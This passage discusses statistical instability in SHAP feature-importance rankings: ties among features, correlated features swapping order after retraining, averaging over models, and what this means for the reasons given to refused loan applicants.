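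Testing a top-k set is harder than testing one pair. For A at k = 3, each of the three features in the set has to rank above each of the three outside it, which takes nine tests. The data also determine which features are compared, so the usual error rates don't hold exactly. Goldwasser and Hooker's *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, which Conti and colleagues cite, is about this problem.

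Ties found this way don't always divide the features into separate groups. With five runs and noise of half a percentage point, the typical Z among the features below missed payments is 1.6 for neighbours and 3.2 for features two places apart. Low savings then ties with loan size, and loan size ties with loan duration, but low savings ranks above loan duration. A display that divides the features into tiers would have to separate two tied features or group two that rank differently.

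### Why correlated features swap after retraining

Retraining raises a further difficulty when two features carry much the same information. Caraker and colleagues give the example of income and the debt-to-income ratio. One training run may produce a model that relies mainly on income, and another an equally accurate model that relies mainly on the ratio. They ask for a ranking with three properties:

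- It is faithful if it puts one feature above another whenever the model gives the first a larger attribution.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model.
- It is complete if it ranks every pair of features.

No ranking can be faithful, complete and stable when the two models order income and the ratio differently. A complete ranking has to put one of these features first, and a stable ranking has to put the same one first for both models. A ranking that does both is therefore unfaithful to one of the models.

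The proof is short because it assumes that two such models exist. Caraker and colleagues argue that they must exist if the two features play symmetrical roles in the data, because exchanging the features in any model gives another model that is just as accurate. Real features are seldom exactly symmetrical, and correlation alone does not make their order unstable. In Caraker and colleagues' Lending Club data, a borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but their order was stable because age was about three times as important. The abstract's claim that ranking a collinear pair reduces to a coin flip therefore holds only for features that are also about equally important. Such pairs are near-ties, and the noise in their order comes from retraining.

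Whether the result matters also depends on what the explanation is for. A bank that has refused an applicant must explain the model it used, not another it might have trained, so it can give up stability across models and keep the other two properties. A researcher who wants to know which measurements predict cancer needs that stability, because a result that depends on the random seed is weak evidence about the disease.

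The paper is a May 2026 preprint by three independent researchers. They used Lean, a program that checks proofs, to verify the main theorem and many others. Their verification is good evidence that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but it doesn't show that real datasets meet those assumptions.

One of their experiments separates the effect of retraining from sampling noise. They reran SHAP 20 times on a single neural network trained on breast cancer data, with 50 new background rows each time. Of the 435 pairs of features, 11 per cent changed order in more than a tenth of the runs. With 200 background rows, this fell to 4 per cent. When they retrained the network 20 times instead, the figure was 87 per cent. More computation can therefore stabilise most of the pairs that change order when SHAP is rerun, but not those that change order when the network is retrained. The rankings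 are based on averages over many patients, so sampling noise would probably be larger for an individual explanation.

### Averaging over models and reporting ties

Caraker and colleagues propose giving up completeness. They train many models, average each feature's mean absolute SHAP value over them, and report features as tied when the averages don't clearly differ. The bank can keep using its existing model for predictions. To bring the reversal rate for the averages below 5 per cent, it needs to train about 2.71σ²/D² models, where D is the average gap between the two features and σ is the standard deviation of that gap across models. The calculation is the same as the earlier one for averaging SHAP runs.

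Very close features take many models to separate. Two tumour measurements in the breast cancer data have a correlation of 0.98, and by the formula it would take about 120 models to separate them. Their order still differed between averages over 25 models 30 per cent of the time. The paper reports no disagreement with 50 models, but it had only 50 models to draw on, so every average of 50 would have been the same.

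Averaging alone doesn't produce ties, because two averages are almost never exactly equal. In a simulation with highly correlated features, single models ordered related features differently 19 per cent of the time, and averages over 25 models did so 4 per cent of the time. The averages ranked all 40 related pairs. Another method, which left pairs unranked when their confidence intervals overlapped, had a disagreement rate of 3 per cent but ranked only about 22 of the 40 pairs. Much of its stability came from leaving pairs unranked, so a fair comparison should report the share of unranked pairs as well as the share of reversals.

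Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets to find out how common the problem is. They trained 20 gradient-boosted tree models on each and looked at pairs of features with a correlation above 0.5. In 52 datasets (68 per cent), at least one such pair changed order in more than 10 per cent of the models.

The survey counted a dataset as unstable if any correlated pair swapped, even at the bottom of the ranking, so the introduction is wrong to present the 68 per cent rate as the share of datasets in which the most important feature changes. Datasets with more features have more pairs that could swap, which helps explain why the rate was 35 per cent for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93 per cent for the rest. The survey shows that swaps between correlated features are common, but not how often they affect the features people see. The paper also gives two different figures, 60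 and 32 per cent, for the survey's power to detect a pair near the threshold, so its claim that the true rate is higher than 68 per cent is hard to assess.

### What a tie means for the applicant

For a simulation in the same paper, Caraker and colleagues generated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income and three unrelated features, and trained 25 models on them. For 43 per cent of the 6,602 refused applicants, the main reason for refusal depended on the model. The most common swap was between salary and bonus.

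When two features are interchangeable in meaning, a tie is a good answer, and a metric that counts a swap between them as a full disagreement exaggerates the instability. Salary and bonus, for example, are both income, so a notice that named low income would cover both and stay the same whichever ranked first. The words "vomit" and "puked" are similarly interchangeable, as are two neighbouring pixels.

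In the loan example, by contrast, low savings, loan size and a short time in the job happen to have similar attributions, but they have no common name and call for different actions. An applicant can ask for a smaller loan tomorrow, while saving more or staying longer in a job takes months. A swap doesn't matter to a statistician who can see that the features are tied, but an applicant who sees only one of them gets different advice depending on the random sample and can't tell that another reason counted about as much.

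A defender of comparing values could reply that the advice is about equally good either way. If low savings raised the estimated risk by 6 points and loan size raised it by 5.5, neither notice leaves out an important reason. That is fair as a claim about how much each reason contributed to the refusal, but an attribution doesn't measure how hard a feature is to change, or how far the estimate would fall if the applicant changed it.

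Listing every tied reason would avoid an arbitrary choice, but the five lesser features in A could all be tied at higher noise levels. With missed payments, that would make six reasons, more than the CFPB's suggested maximum of four. The lender could also choose among tied reasons by a fixed rule, such as preferring those that an applicant can change soonest. The lender can justify such a rule to the applicant, unlike a fixed random seed. Some instability would remain, because a feature close to the limit for a tie can be in the tied group in one analysis and not in the next.
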